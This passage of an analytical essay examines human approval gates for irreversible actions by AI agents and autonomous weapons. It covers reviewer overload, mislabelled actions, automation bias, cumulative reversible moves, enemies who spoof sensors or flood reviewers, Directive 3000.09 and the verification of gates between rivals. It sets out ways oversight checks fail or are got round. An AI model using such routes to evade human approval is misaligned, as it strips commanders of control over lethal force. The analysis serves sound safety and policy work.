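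These averages also depend on cases arriving evenly. If 50 of the 100 cases arrived within an hour, as they might in a crisis, a single reviewer would need more than four hours to get through them, and the last case would wait over three hours. At least five reviewers would have to be on duty to keep up.

### Wrong labels

A gate that mistakes some reversible actions for irreversible ones needs far more staff. In the example with only 100 irreversible actions a day, suppose the software also flags one reversible action in 1,000 by mistake. That adds almost 10,000 cases a day, so the gate needs about 105 reviewers instead of one, and 99 per cent of the cases they review do not need their approval.

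The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the software overlooks one irreversible action in 20, five a day will go ahead without review. With an error rate of one in 10,000, one of these would be a mistake every 2,000 days on average. The real rate could be much higher if the two programs' errors are correlated.

Designers can make software treat anything unfamiliar as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, give a similar example from medicine. Software that helps hospital nurses decide who needs urgent care should lean towards calling a case urgent, even though this makes the queue longer, because sending a critically ill patient to the waiting room is much worse than treating a mild case as urgent.

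Huang and Zhou also suggest sorting actions by potential damage as well as by reversibility. Their gate blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This would let a navy's system fire a routine signal flare without approval, even though firing it can't be undone. The rules have to be detailed enough to make such distinctions, but Huang and Zhou warn that very detailed rules become a burden to maintain.

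### Habitual approval

Reviewers who approve almost every request may start approving out of habit, without checking. If one request in 10,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 96 a day will see a wrong one about once every 104 working days.

Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that having a person oversee an automated system gives a false sense of security. People tend to rely on such systems even when the evidence contradicts the system, a tendency known as automation bias. Oktenli also fears that human authority will shrink to giving approval "one click at a time".

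A participant in the Magentic-UI study behaved much like this. They noticed that the assistant was looking up an aquarium's ticket prices on an unofficial website, which defeated the purpose of the task, and decided to trust it anyway. Little was at stake, but a tired reviewer might not even notice such a problem.

Slowing only the irreversible steps partly answers this objection, because a reviewer who sees five requests a day can take each one seriously. This works only if the gate does not flag too many harmless actions. The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the system making the request, as the officers had in June 1980.

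Commanders could also test reviewers by mixing in requests that they should refuse. With one such request a week, a reviewer who approved everything would soon be noticed. The tests would need to be carefully isolated from the weapons, because test software caused the false alarm of November 1979.

Some of Kahn's evidence, however, supports less human control. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the computer is better at the manoeuvre and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. A gate is worthwhile only where a person can judge the action better than the machine, or can at least notice mistakes the machine misses.

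### Reversible steps that combine

Reversible steps can lead to a position that cannot be reversed. Suppose a drone has enough fuel to fly 100 kilometres and moves away from its base 10 kilometres at a time. It can reverse each of the first five moves. After the sixth, it is 60 kilometres away with fuel for only 40, so it cannot return. The sixth move is the same type of move as the first, so a gate that classifies moves by type would allow both.

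A gate can catch this by checking where a move would leave the drone, since fuel and distance are easy to measure. It is much harder to foresee how an opponent will interpret 200 drones that have each moved a short distance. A limit on the total, like the one Knight Capital lacked, would help.

Huang and Zhou recommend several layers of limits for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. A software agent might have a restricted network connection, a spending limit and access to only one set of files. Such limits work even when nobody has predicted the harmful combination, because they restrict the damage rather than particular sequences of actions. They also restrict what the agent can usefully do.

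Annett and Giordano (2026) object more broadly in *Synthesized Command & Control* that it is far too late to involve a person when an AI system asks for approval of a particular strike. By then, software may have chosen which sensors to rely on and which targets to show, so the officer sees only what it selected.

This is a good reason to involve people earlier, but not to remove the final approval step. An officer who helped choose the targets can still discover a mistake just before the strike. Magentic-UI does both by asking users to approve a plan before the assistant starts, and then to approve its irreversible steps. Many participants edited the plan, usually to add their own preferences.

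### Opponents who exploit the gate

An enemy who knows that a weapon is being held for approval may try to destroy it during the hold. If the enemy destroys such weapons at random times, and they survive for an hour on average, the risk of losing a weapon is about 0.8 per cent during a 30-second hold and about 8 per cent during a five-minute hold. Commanders can reduce the risk by hiding or dispersing the weapons.

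An enemy could also overload the review step. If decoys caused a system to request 60 strikes in an hour, a reviewer who could check only 12 would leave 48 unchecked. Those 48 would lapse under hold and abort, including any that concerned real targets. They would go ahead under delayed execution, and the enemy might have arranged for some of them to hit the wrong people. More reviewers would help, and so would software that put the most urgent requests first.

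Jamming the connection between a weapon and its commander is even simpler. ARI considers the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a weapon that needs approval is useless once it loses contact. But it also points out that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon. Hold and abort gives up some attacks to avoid that risk. A commander could approve a few well-defined targets before the connection fails, as long as the weapon can recognise when those targets have changed.

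In August 2026, another article from the Modern War Institute examined what happens when a connection or sensor recovers. If the software restores full permission as soon as one measurement returns to normal, an enemy might deliberately produce that measurement, for instance by letting a clean position signal through for a few seconds. Designers could have the software withdraw permission quickly but restore it only after several independent sensors have agreed for some minutes.

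An opponent who has no gate still has an advantage, but these measures limit it to the delay on a small number of actions. Both sides can scout, jam and manoeuvre at the same speed. If the first missile salvo decides the outcome, even that delay may be too long.

### When holding fire is irreversible

A ship that does not shoot down an incoming missile may lose its crew. If the missile will arrive in 20 seconds and the ship must wait 30 seconds for approval to fire, it cannot fire in time. In this case, not acting is the irreversible step, and slowing the decision increases the danger.

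ARI proposes exempting defensive weapons, but a blanket exemption would allow more accidents like the one in 2003, when a defensive battery shot down a British Tornado.

A better rule would reverse the default when failing to act is more dangerous than acting. Suppose a missile will arrive in 40 seconds and the ship's gun needs 10 seconds to stop it. The system could give the crew up to 30 seconds to forbid the shot, and fire if they didn't. For an attack on a distant target, it would abort if nobody answered. The same ship could use both rules, depending on which mistake would do more irreversible harm.

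The crew could also approve the conditions for automatic fire in advance. They might allow the gun to fire only at small, fast objects flying straight at the ship, within a certain area and for the next two hours. This lets the crew make the decision at a calmer moment. It also gives an enemy a reason to make an airliner or a friendly aircraft look like a missile, so the crew should still be able to stop the gun at any time.

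### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions, which resembles hold and abort.

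The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions depend on the type of weapon and its purpose, not on whether its effects can be undone. One exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include some kinds of jamming and so overlaps with reversible action. Another covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, even though shooting down a target cannot be undone.

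According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive's original 2012 version aimed to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Making an action reversible is one way to reduce the consequences, so a rule about reversibility would fit that aim.

A gate on irreversible strikes might also avoid the dispute over what counts as an autonomous weapon, because it could apply to any weapon, however autonomous. Tan (2026) discusses the lack of agreement on that definition in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

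On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the 2023 directive, so its rules on testing and human judgement may change. Senator Gallego's office says the Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

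Congress has been moving towards firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) covers the Senate committee stage. A rule about lethal force would cover many irreversible actions, but not the destruction of an uncrewed satellite.

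### Could rivals agree on gates?

A government might install gates without any agreement, because they protect it from its own mistakes. Suppose an accidental war would do 1,000 units of damage to each of two rivals, and a gate on one side's weapons reduces the yearly chance of such a war by 0.2 percentage points. Each gate prevents an expected 2 units of damage a year to each rival, whichever of them installs it.

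Now suppose that a country with a gate loses 1 unit a year from military disadvantage if its rival has none, and that the rival gains the same amount. Each country should install a gate whatever the other does, since it gains 2 units and loses at most 1.

If the disadvantage of being slower is 3 units, neither government will install a gate alone, although each would gain 4 if both did. An agreement would help, but each could gain another unit by secretly removing its gate. Governments are most tempted to cheat when speed gives a large advantage, so verification matters most then.

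Checking a gate would be difficult, because its owner could change the software after an inspection. Hardware is harder to change quickly, but inspectors would have to look for hidden ways around it, and few governments would let a rival study their weapons that closely. Waivers like those in ARI's proposal would make a rival even less sure that the delay was in force, because a commander could lawfully switch it off in a crisis.

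Records of past approvals also would not prove that an officer really considered each request. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has altered a record since it was made, but a government could have software approve every strike and sign the records in an officer's name.

Governments have some common ground on automation bias. Kahn notes that both the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States supports, and the draft text of UN talks on autonomous weapons mention it. But the declaration is not legally binding, and outsiders can hardly check whether a country's officers rely too much on their computers.

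Rivals could verify where weapons are more easily than how their software works. They might agree to keep armed drones 50 kilometres from a disputed border and allow only unarmed ones closer. At 200 kilometres an hour, an armed drone would need 15 minutes to reach the border, and the other side could watch for it with radar. No software update could remove that delay, but the agreed distance would not help against missiles that cover 50 kilometres in a minute.
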